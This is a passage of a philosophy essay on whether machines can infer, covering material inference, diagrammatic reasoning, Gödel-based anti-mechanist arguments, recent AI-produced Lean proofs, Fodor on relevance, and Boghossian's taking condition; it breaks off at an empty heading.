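If material inferences come first, logic must have some role other than certifying them. Ulf Hlobil and Brandom propose one in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). They begin with sentences that contain no logical words, and a record of which sentences are good reasons for which others. They then add "if", "not" and the other logical words, using rules that settle every new case from the ones already recorded.

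Let S be "someone strikes the match", F "the match is in a strong field" and L "the match lights". Write "S ∴ L" for the inference from S to L. The record contains two verdicts, that S ∴ L is good and that S, F ∴ L is bad. The rule for "if" is that some premises support (A → B) exactly when those premises together with A support B. Two new verdicts follow:

- (S → L) is acceptable with no premises at all, because S ∴ L is good.
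- F ∴ (S → L) is bad, because F, S ∴ L is bad.

So people may say "if someone strikes the match, it lights" until they learn about the field, and then they must take it back. The rule for "if" lets speakers put an inference they already accept into a sentence, which others can then deny or ask them to defend. It adds no information about matches. Brandom calls this view of logic expressivism.

The system keeps all the truths of classical logic. Hlobil and Brandom usually assume that an inference is good whenever its conclusion is among its premises. L ∴ L is therefore good whatever L means, which makes (L → L) acceptable on any subject. Together with their other rules, this assumption yields the other classical truths in a similar way.

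They do have to give up something. In the derivation about Fred, every line became available as a premise for later lines. Suppose we allow that here, so that if S supports L, and S and L together support some further sentence, then S supports that sentence on its own. Trouble follows in four steps:

1. S, L, F ∴ L is good, because L is among the premises.
2. So S, L ∴ (F → L) is good, by the rule for "if".
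3. S ∴ L is good, so we may drop L from the premises, and S ∴ (F → L) is good.
4. So S, F ∴ L is good, by the rule for "if" again.

But the inference from S and F to L was bad. Hlobil and Brandom keep the rule for "if" and reject the general permission used in step 3, so their reasoner cannot always treat a conclusion as an original premise. This seriously restricts long chains of reasoning. In mathematics, new premises do not defeat old conclusions, so the permission is safe and they can restore it.

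### Reasoning with maps and diagrams

All these inferences, formal or material, lead from sentences to sentences. In 1971, the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* that valid inference does not need sentences. He was responding to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a robot to decide what to do by proving in a formal language that its plan would work. Many philosophers at the time thought that diagrams might help people find a proof, but that the real proof had to be purely logical.

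One of Sloman's examples uses circles to stand for groups of people in a room. Circle A is the men, B the students and C the redheads. One diagram shows A inside B, and another shows B and C apart. From these we can draw a third, with A and C apart. Whether each diagram is accurate depends on who is in the room, but if the first two are accurate, the third must be too.

Another example has two levers, each pivoted at its centre, joined by a string that runs round a pulley. Suppose the pulley is above the levers and the taut string connects their inner ends. If the outer end of the left lever goes up, its inner end goes down and pulls the string. That lifts the inner end of the right lever, so its outer end goes down. An arrow on the far left of the drawing therefore justifies an arrow on the far right. Sloman suggests drawing the arrows in between for anyone who cannot see this at once, as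 a teacher might fill in the missing lines of a proof.

Sloman defines validity broadly enough to cover both cases. A step from some representations to a new one is valid if their structure and the way we interpret them guarantee that the new one fits every situation that the earlier ones all fit. Logical validity is the special case in which the representations are sentences and the relevant structure is logical. Sloman admits that the rules for interpreting his drawings would be hard to spell out. Until someone does so, the steps may be valid without being rigorous, because a rigorous proof has to indicate the rules that justify each step.

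Sloman calls pictures, maps and scale models largely analogical, because relations between their parts represent relations between the parts of what they depict. He contrasts them with Fregean representations, such as the formulas of logic, which are built by applying one expression to another. For example, the phrase "the brother of the wife of Tom" contains "the wife of Tom", although the wife is not part of her brother. The phrase has the structure of a procedure for finding the man, not the structure of the man himself.

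Some material inferences need no postulate connecting "west" with "east" when the information is on a map. To record that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton on a map with north at the top, one puts Pittsburgh to the left, which also puts Princeton to the right. In a list of sentences, W*ab* can appear without E*ba* until some rule adds it. However, a map is good only for certain subjects, and can mislead even about those. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific, but many flat maps of the world put them at opposite edges. Sloman thought that the generality of Fregean languages might account for the richness of human thought. He expected a robot that moved around in space to do better with something more like a map, because general languages need elaborate heuristics to deal with particular problems efficiently.

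Diagrammatic reasoning is still syntactic. Sloman describes the relations that make it valid as "structural (syntactic)". Whether one circle is inside another is a fact about marks on paper, just like whether an arrow stands between two letters, and a program can check it without knowing anything about students. The diagrams do lack the syntax of sentences. Sloman made this point against the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who had complained that his colleagues concentrated on form and ignored content. Sloman thought their real mistake was to consider too few types of representation.

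### Material inference in machines

A machine can carry out a material inference as easily as a formal one, as the zoo's computer did when it replaced "elephant" with "animal". Programmers can store the connections one by one, as rules or as postulates, but the match example shows how large that task is. Twenty basic sentences can be combined into more than a million possible sets of premises, and when a new premise can overturn a conclusion, a judgment about one set may not hold for a larger one.

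Alternatively, a machine could learn the connections. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models do this, and that Brandom's theory describes them better than theories that define meaning by truth or reference. A model learns the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" from the way people use the words, without being given the premise that all apples are fruit, and stores it in its numerical weights. Arai and Tsugawa point out that it learns "if" and "not" in the same way, whereas programmers wrote logical operators into earlier systems. They conclude that inference in language models is material rather than formal.

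That conclusion conflates how a model acquires a step with what makes the step good. A student can learn detachment from examples without seeing the rule and still produce formally valid arguments. A model trained on enough sentences with "or" might likewise acquire a procedure that works whatever the other words are. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a computation content-specific when its steps are reliable only because of the particular contents involved. Telling the two kinds of processing apart would require examining the model's internal workings.

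Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer Fodor and Lepore. A model is trained on "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" as strings of text, with no label marking the first as true by meaning and the second as a claim about cows. Because the model learns both by the same mechanism, Arai and Tsugawa see no fundamental difference between them. But a model could also learn a difference from how the words are used in its training text. People write freely about gentle brown cows, but hardly ever about married bachelors except to make a philosophical point.

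Brandom thinks reasoning requires more than having the right connections. Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as committing oneself and becoming responsible for what one has said. Others may always ask what entitles the speaker to the claim. To understand the claim, one has to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it and what it is incompatible with. In *Making It Explicit*, he compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements. This social requirement differs from the taking condition, which concerns the reasoner's own attitude to the premises.

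The zoo's computer fails this test, because it goes on printing that Fred is an animal even after Nadia tells it that he is a bronze statue. A language model can withdraw the claim and explain why, so its replies at least resemble moves in Brandom's game. Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing responsibility in the way developers train chatbots. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts will rank highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret low rankings as the kind of sanctions that, in Brandom's theory, help establish what is correct.

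Brandom's own work exposes a weakness in the comparison, because he insists on the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. If raters consistently preferred the answer that apples are rainbow-coloured, the training would teach the model to give that answer, but it would still be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa accept that people can easily distort what a model says in this way, and they respond with a theory on which truth, for a chatbot, depends on agreement between the model and the people it deals with. But human communities also correct their shared mistakes, often because somebody looks at the thing in question, which the text-only models Arai and Tsugawa discuss cannot do. They leave open whether such models really use concepts in Brandom's sense.

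## Where formal rules run out: arithmetic, context and relevance

Even a system that has all the facts it needs about elephants and matches may still reason only by rules about symbols. Philosophers have given several reasons to think that such rules cannot do everything a good reasoner does. One comes from a theorem about arithmetic. Another is that the meaning of ordinary sentences depends on who says them, when and where. Jerry Fodor added a third, the difficulty of telling which facts are relevant to a question.

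### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, with addition and multiplication of whole numbers, leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The theorem covers systems whose axioms and rules are definite enough for a machine to check whether something is a proof. It is compatible with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms. The unproved sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false under some other interpretation that also satisfies the axioms.

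Call the system S. Gödel gave each formula and each proof in S a code number. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "*n* codes a proof of formula *m*" is a relation between numbers that S can express, just as it can express "*n* is divisible by *m*". He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly if no number codes a proof of G in S. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose S proves G. Then some number codes that proof.
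2. S can carry out particular calculations, so it also proves that this number codes a proof of G.
3. That contradicts G, so S is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G. No number codes a proof of G, so G is true.

Krajewski (2020) notes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that we can express the Gödel sentence G as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

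Gödel's second theorem follows because S can carry out these four steps itself, and so proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove its own consistency, it could derive G by detachment, but a consistent S cannot prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas and Penrose

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel had refuted the view that the mind is a machine. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gives an argument that Krajewski divides into four steps:

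1. A machine has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and types of operation, so its possible outputs correspond to the theorems of some formal system S.
2. A machine equivalent to the mind would have to produce truths of arithmetic, because minds do.
3. If S is inconsistent, the machine is no model of a rational mind. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G as a truth.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the person can do something the machine cannot.

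Adding G to the machine's axioms makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. A machine programmed to keep adding such sentences forever still has an unprovable truth, because the program for adding them is finite and the enlarged system is therefore still a formal system. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that anyone who beats a machine this way beats only one at a time. Lucas replied that this is enough, because someone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent moves first.

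Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people at almost everything else. Even if his argument works, it shows only that no machine can do everything a mind can. A machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence might still make many good inferences about other things.

Most logicians reject the argument at step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes "if S is consistent, then G", and S can prove that too. To go further than S, a person has to know that S is consistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. Knowing this may be easy for a small system and impossible for one complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Frege believed his system of logic was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to that system would have declared its Gödel sentence, G, true. G would have been false, because in Frege's logic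 everything follows from a contradiction, so the system proves G.

Lucas saw this difficulty and wrote that we can at best call the machine consistent "provided we are". He compares people's contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a machine, since people correct them when they notice. Krajewski also finds it hard to believe that human thought is hopelessly inconsistent. But believing that we are consistent doesn't prove it, and a machine could reproduce any completely rigorous proof. Krajewski argues that such a machine would then have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

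In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) says he could have used a simpler theorem of Turing's but preferred Gödel's because it raises questions of truth. Appealing to truth does not answer Putnam's objection, since a person who cannot tell whether a formal system S is consistent cannot tell whether its Gödel sentence G is true either.

Krajewski also argues against turning Lucas's trick into a mechanical procedure. Suppose that, given any machine that produces only truths of arithmetic, the procedure outputs a sentence the machine does not produce. A machine could then list all the procedure's outputs. If they were all true, the procedure, given this machine, would have to output a sentence that was not on the list. But the list contains all its outputs, so at least one must be false. Lucas could avoid this by insisting that his own way of finding Gödel sentences is not mechanical, but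 that is what he was trying to prove.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar arguments in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Krajewski accepts this conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that they follow a sound algorithm too complicated for them to recognise as sound. Penrose found this possibility unbelievable, because mathematicians insist on reducing every proof to simple and obvious steps. However, the steps of a finished proof can be obvious even if the process of finding it is not.

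Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second and more interesting argument in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose we know that our mathematical abilities are equivalent to those of a system T, and also know that we are sound. Then we know that T is sound, and that it stays sound, and so consistent, if we add the true statement that we are equivalent to T. But by Gödel's second theorem the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, although it is supposed to capture everything we know. Penrose blames the assumption that we are equivalent to T. According to Krajewski, Chalmers replied that the assumption that we know we are sound leads to a contradiction even without the assumption about T. Perhaps we are sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

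### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. Both may be true. To see why at least one must be, suppose that everything people could ever prove is true, and that some machine produces exactly those truths. Then the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but no person could prove it, and no person could prove its negation either, because the negation is false. According to the philosopher Peter Koellner, Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

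Krajewski reports that Gödel believed the mind surpasses machines because he was convinced that no mathematical problem is permanently beyond human reach. The theorem does not establish this, so anyone who uses the disjunction against machines needs that premise or a substitute for it. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang in 1972 that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, but that they could never prove it was equivalent, or even that it produced only correct theorems about numbers.

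### Mathematical proofs by AI

In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, from attempts at about 4,000 problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is reportedly about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

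OpenAI also produced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, an important theory in particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of physicists and mathematicians examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In a statement earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the definitions in the Lean code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. OpenAI's first formal statement of the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly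 credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

A much smaller example shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, contains two lines of code that look like this theorem. Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass the check, but a proof might pass if the mistranslated statement happened to be true. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, and the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem.

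Lu, Deng and colleagues built a system to deal with "statement drift", in which the formal statement moves away from the intended one ("Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE", 2026). Under human supervision, their AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove a theorem in quantum computing theory. They also corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published proof.

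These results show that machines can handle what Haugeland called the control problem, at least in much of mathematics. They also weaken Penrose's reason for rejecting an algorithm too complicated to understand. A computer can check every step of a proof that a large model produces, even though nobody can tell from the model's numerical weights why it tried a particular step.

They do not settle Lucas's argument. Every theorem that Lean correctly accepts is a theorem of Lean's own formal system, so a longer list of such theorems cannot show that the system has no Gödel sentence. But that sentence doesn't give people an advantage over the model. A model can write out Gödel's reasoning and conclude, as a person would, that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. To go further, either of them needs grounds for trusting the system, and these come partly from experience. Xena mentions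 that Lean has had one soundness bug and may have others.

### "Bob looks tired"

Kuczynski argues that formal rules fail much sooner than this, in ordinary conversation. Suppose you say "Bob looks tired" on Tuesday and "Bob does not look tired" on Wednesday. The second sentence looks like the negation of the first, but you have not contradicted yourself, because the present tense refers to a different time in each. You would have contradicted yourself if you had said both about the same Bob at the same moment. Someone who knew only the syntax of the sentences could not tell these two cases apart.

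The same thing can spoil an argument. "Bob looks tired, Bob looks ill, so somebody looks both tired and ill" is a bad argument if the premises concern different days or different people named Bob. Similarly, if you say "here it is warm" in the kitchen and "here it is cold" in the cellar, it does not follow that some place is both warm and cold. Kuczynski takes the point from Jon Barwise and John Perry, who concluded that consequence "is simply not a relation between purely syntactic elements". The derivation about Fred avoided this trouble because an interpretation gives the name *a* the same referent on every line, whereas in conversation a repeated word may refer to different things.

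An obvious remedy is to put the context into the sentence. We can write T*bt* for "Bob looks tired at time *t*" and give Tuesday noon and Wednesday noon different symbols. "Bob looks tired on Tuesday" and "Bob does not look tired on Wednesday" then no longer have the form of a sentence and its negation, so a machine will not mistake them for a contradiction. Different people named Bob can have different symbols too. Philosophers call such sentences eternal, because their truth does not depend on the time or the speaker.

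Kuczynski objects that eternal sentences would be a poor medium for thought. A person can believe that she is thirsty at 2.05 p.m. on 12 July 2005 without realising that this is the present time, and she goes to the tap because she thinks "I am thirsty now". He also doubts that a language could consist only of eternal sentences, since it is hard to see how "2005" could come to refer to a particular year if nobody could say "it is now 2005". So he argues that defenders of the computational theory face a dilemma. Operations on the syntax of mental symbols will not follow logic if the symbols depend on context, but symbols that do not depend on context will not give an animal the information it needs about its surroundings.

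But a system can use both kinds of symbol. Suppose the zoo's computer stores the time of Fred's last meal and compares it with its clock every minute. When the difference reaches six hours, it prints "Feed Fred now". Unlike the stored record, this message is not eternal. Every step follows a rule about marks, but the word "now" refers to the right time only because the clock is running and correctly set. Logicians can also write rules for words like "now" without eliminating them. David Kaplan, whose work Kuczynski cites, developed a logic in which an argument is valid if it preserves truth in every context, with the context kept the same from premises to conclusion.

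No such rule can ensure that the context stays the same, that the clock is right or that two records filed under "Bob" concern one man. People have no such assurance either. If Nadia hears that Bob looks tired and that Bob looks ill, and does not know that the zoo employs two Bobs and that each remark is about a different one, she will conclude that one man looks both tired and ill, without any lapse in logic. So Kuczynski is right that the syntax of ordinary sentences does not determine which arguments are good. But people keep track of times, places and other people through connections with their surroundings, and a machine with a clock already has a simple connection of this kind. For his point to count against machines, Kuczynski would also have to show that they cannot have the other connections people rely on.

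### Fodor on relevance

Fodor had done much to promote the idea that thinking is the formal manipulation of symbols, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that this idea fails for much of human thinking. He argued that it cannot account for abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which a reasoner accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals.

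Suppose Nadia arrives one morning to find Fred's pen empty and both locks fastened. She concludes that the vet has taken him for an examination, since thieves are unlikely to lock up after themselves and Fred can't work the locks. She has ignored most of what she knows, including the price of bananas and the date of the French Revolution, but almost any fact might be relevant. If bananas had become so expensive that the zoo had begun to lend out its elephants, she would have to reconsider her conclusion.

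Fodor's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A computation of the kind he had defended responds to the syntax of the symbols it operates on. A sentence's syntax is local, because it depends only on the sentence's parts and their arrangement.
2. The quality of an explanation depends on global properties, which involve the rest of what the reasoner believes. They include how simple the explanation leaves the whole set of beliefs and how many established beliefs it would overturn.
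3. A belief can therefore matter a great deal in one set of beliefs and hardly at all in another, although its syntax is the same in both. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive.
4. So a process that responds only to the syntax of individual sentences cannot judge explanations properly.

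Fodor pointed out that if a machine joined all its beliefs into one enormous sentence, the relations among them would belong to the syntax of that sentence, and a formal process could in principle respond to them. But no mind could go through everything it believes each time it had to explain something. The machine could examine only the relevant beliefs, but it would need a way to tell which ones those were. Fodor expected rules of thumb to have the same problem, because choosing the right one for the occasion also requires judging what is relevant. AI researchers knew a version of this difficulty as the frame problem.

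Probabilities helped with the struck match, and they might seem to help here too. Floridi and colleagues set out the standard rule, Bayes' theorem, in this form:

P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to how likely *h* makes the evidence, times how probable *h* was beforehand. Suppose the vet takes Fred away on one morning in 50, and thieves on one in 100,000. Suppose also that the chance of finding the pen empty and locked is 0.9 if the vet took him and 0.3 if thieves did. The products are 0.018 and 0.000003, which makes the vet 6,000 times more probable. A machine can do this arithmetic easily. But the figure of one in 50 depends on everything Nadia knows about the zoo. If she remembers that the vet is on holiday in Peru, she must lower it, though nothing in the formula shows that the holiday is relevant.

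Fodor concluded that nobody knew how people perform abduction, and that the computational theory he had defended could be only part of the truth about the mind. He did not think abduction was magic, since people manage it and he took them to be physical creatures. His argument counts against machines in general only if no other kind of computation could do better.

### Language models and the best explanation

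Language models test that premise. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that they are the first AI systems to reason well across domains, meaning subjects such as number, location or the goals of other agents. A domain-general reasoner can combine information from several domains in one inference. He asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. It answered that the table would tilt and gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. He offers this only as an illustration and relies on other researchers' tests for evidence.

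Rothschild denies that such answers are just copied. There is not enough text in the world to contain a ready-made reply to every question people ask a model. Even when a model repeats a passage from its training text, it has to select that passage from everything it could have produced. He regards this selection as an extremely difficult inference problem. It is close to the problem Fodor thought computers could not solve.

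He attributes the models' success to how much language leaves out. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* about 3. A written description records the facts people care about and omits most of the rest, which makes prediction manageable. Whoever writes the question has therefore already picked out some of the relevant facts. Rothschild mentioned the short leg but not the colour of the table. Nobody had selected the facts for Nadia when she looked at the empty pen.

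If models do draw inferences of this kind, Fodor's argument does not rule out machine abduction. A language model runs on an ordinary computer, but it can use all the preceding text in its input to predict each word, rather than applying rules to one sentence at a time, and its weights reflect everything it was trained on. Fodor may therefore have been right about the kind of computation he had defended but wrong to be pessimistic about other kinds. He had no higher hopes for neural networks, and neither did many others at the time. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Richard Samuels, who wrote in 2010 that there were "no remotely plausible connectionist accounts of human reasoning".

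Floridi and colleagues think the models only appear to perform abduction. In one of their examples, a user writes that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that Bob slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and it rates slipping as more plausible. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the many stories in its training text about people slipping on spills. They draw on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, and hold that models do only the first, proposing explanations without checking them against the world. Models also tend to offer an explanation when "I don't know" would be a better answer.

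Part of this criticism concerns what a model understands, which is separate from Fodor's concern. A process could reliably pick out relevant facts without understanding any of them, and it would still do what he thought formal processes could not. The example of Bob doesn't help much in deciding whether models can do this. Floridi and colleagues point out that the model would be wrong if Bob had fainted because of diabetes, but a human detective with the same information could easily make the same mistake. A better test would be to add that Bob is diabetic and had skipped lunch, and see whether the model changes its answer.

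Floridi and colleagues also make a prediction that does bear on Fodor's argument. They expect models to fail when a problem is really new or takes many logical steps, because the models are matching patterns they have seen before. They concede that models come close to human scores at picking the better explanation of events in a short story, but attribute this to training too. Most of their evidence comes from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Rothschild, writing at about the same time, also thought that models were weak at careful mathematical reasoning. The proofs of 2026 have made both judgments out of date. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finding one required many decisions about which earlier results were relevant.

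Mathematics is a favourable case, though. An AI system can try thousands of bad ideas because Lean will reject any invalid proof, and no later discovery can make a valid proof invalid. Floridi and colleagues would say that Lean supplies the checking that the model lacks. Human abduction also depends on outside checks, but in everyday life these are slower and less certain. Nadia, for example, will have to telephone the vet to find out whether Fred is there.

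## What a reasoner must do to draw a conclusion

A machine might pick out the relevant facts and reach the right conclusion without inferring it. The four-premise argument against machines begins with the claim that to infer is to reach a conclusion because one recognises that the premises support it. Most philosophers who debate this claim are concerned with people, and ask what has to happen in someone who thinks "It rained last night, so the streets are wet".

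### When one belief merely causes another

To draw a conclusion, a person must at least be caused to believe it by believing the premises. In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) shows why this is not enough with the example of a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first, because he does not treat his own enjoyment as evidence that other people suffer.

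Requiring the first thought to really support the second would rule out the depressive, but it would also rule out bad reasoning. Someone who goes from "Fred is an elephant" to "Fred smokes" is still reasoning, though badly. Another philosopher, Hilary Kornblith, suggests that in reasoning one mental state leads to another because of what the states are about. But this doesn't rule out the depressive, whose thoughts of fun lead to thoughts of suffering because of what they are about.

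### Carroll's regress

Perhaps the depressive lacks a third belief, that if he is having fun, then there is suffering in the world. The regress that Brandom used against hidden premises also shows that adding such a belief to the premises cannot be what turns a series of thoughts into an inference. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the tortoise asks Achilles to write down three steps from a proof by Euclid:

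- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B. It does not yet accept C, which is the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. The conversation then goes like this:

1. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept C. It agrees, and he adds C to the list.
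2. Achilles says that it must now accept Z. The tortoise replies that this is a new conditional, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Until it accepts D, it need not accept Z.
3. It accepts D as soon as Achilles has written it down. But now there is E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.
4. Months later Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise tells him that several million are still to come.

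The tortoise agrees that every rule is correct but never applies one. Each conditional it accepts only lengthens the list of premises, so to draw a conclusion, a reasoner must at some point apply a rule of inference instead of adding it as another premise.

The small formal system with three rules can illustrate Carroll's point, though he was not writing about machines. Suppose an engineer deletes detachment, the rule that takes the machine from S and (S → T) to T. To compensate, she stores the sentence (S → ((S → T) → T)), which is true whatever S and T mean. The machine now has S, (S → T) and the new sentence, but it has no way to write T from them. Storing more conditionals would not help. The engineer has to put detachment back into the program as an instruction, rather than store it as data.

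### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian's own answer starts from Frege's remark that to infer is to make a judgment because we know that other truths justify it. Boghossian weakens this because people also infer from false premises and draw conclusions that their premises do not support. His taking condition is that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. A reasoner can take premises to support a conclusion when they do not, but can recognise support only where it exists. Someone who infers from Fred's being an elephant that he smokes takes the premise to support the conclusion, although it does not. The first premise of the argument against machines therefore needs the same correction, or it would imply that nobody ever reasons badly.

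According to Boghossian, the depressive does not infer because he does not take his fun to support the claim about suffering. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, adds that people are responsible for how they reason. We criticise people for jumping to conclusions, but we don't blame them for impressions their visual system produces, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make two lines of the same length look unequal. He thinks this difference makes sense only if reasoning is something a person does, and that the taking condition explains how it can be. The reasoner is trying to work out what follows, and draws the conclusion because it seems to follow.

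He has several further reasons:

- It is always appropriate to put "so" or "therefore" before a conclusion. These words seem to express that the speaker takes the premises to support it.
- A mathematician ought to worry on learning that the premises of an inference do not guarantee its conclusion, while a scientist may have claimed only that they make it likely. The two differ in how they take their premises to be related to their conclusions.
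- It is incoherent to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference". The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a similar oddity in "It is raining, but I don't believe it". If inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion, the speaker is denying what they have just taken to be so.
- Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person could not infer it from them in one step, even if willing to be irrational. Without a proof, nobody but an extraordinary mathematician could take the axioms to support it.

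The incoherent remark may support Boghossian less than he thinks. In *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), Hlobil argues that a theory of inference should have to explain why the remark is incoherent, and that this is a better test of a theory than whether it meets the taking condition. He argues that Boghossian's account fails this test.

Boghossian imagines a creature naturally wired to go straight from the axioms to Fermat's theorem. This example bears more directly on machines, since a programmer could give a computer the same rule. The rule would never lead from truth to falsehood, but Boghossian holds that the creature has not inferred the theorem, because a designer can wire in any transition, good or bad, without the creature approving of it.

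### Two regresses

Boghossian questions whether taking is a kind of belief, because he doubts that everyone who reasons has beliefs about premises and conclusions. In his example, two children are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no idea what it is for one belief to justify another.

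We could credit Luke with something simpler, a belief in a conditional that links his premises to his conclusion. If this belief is another premise, Luke is in the tortoise's position. If it stays in the background, we need to say how a background belief differs from a premise. But a premise is a belief on which the reasoner bases the conclusion, and the account was supposed to explain what it is to base a conclusion on a belief.

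The taking condition also faces two regresses, which Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls the ingress and egress regresses. The first concerns how a reasoner gets into the state of taking, and the second concerns how the reasoner gets from that state to the conclusion. When Nadia found Fred's pen empty and both locks fastened, she concluded that the vet had taken him. According to the taking condition, she took the state of the pen to support this conclusion. If that taking was a belief, it had to be justified for her conclusion to be justified. If she could justify it only by inference, that earlier inference needed a taking of its own, which also needed a justification, and so on, so she could never have begun.

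The egress regress arises even if Nadia has a perfectly justified taking, because she still has to use it:

1. That the pen is empty and locked supports the conclusion that the vet has taken Fred.
2. The pen is empty and locked.
3. So the vet has taken Fred.

This is also an inference, so it needs another taking, which Nadia would have to use in turn. Justifying the first line without inference would stop the ingress regress, but not this one.

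In 2012 Boghossian hoped to avoid both problems by treating inference as following a rule. Suppose someone's rule is to answer every email at once. To follow it, she has to know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must answer it. If inferring in turn requires following a rule, nobody can do either. Boghossian decided that following a rule must be a basic notion that philosophers cannot analyse. Crispin Wright (2012) agreed that moving the process into unconscious mechanisms would not rescue an account that had to satisfy the taking condition, and concluded that philosophers should drop the condition.

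By 2018 Boghossian held instead that basic takings come from intuitions, states in which something simply seems true. A person has a vivid impression that whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true, q must also be true. If an intuition can justify without needing justification itself, as a visual experience arguably can, the ingress regress never starts.

Boghossian responds to the egress regress with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This intention is general and conditional, like a taking. He thinks it controls the player's strokes without the player having to infer anything from it, so a taking could control a conclusion in the same way.

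Few people who infer that the streets are wet notice any impression that their premises support that conclusion. Boghossian replies that in quick inferences people take their premises to support the conclusion tacitly. Similarly, someone with a new phone at first deliberately follows the rules for unlocking it. Later she unlocks it while thinking of something else, but the rules still guide her, and she tries to recall them if the phone doesn't unlock. He also warns against relying on introspection, because many conscious states have no distinctive feel.

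### Smithies's objections

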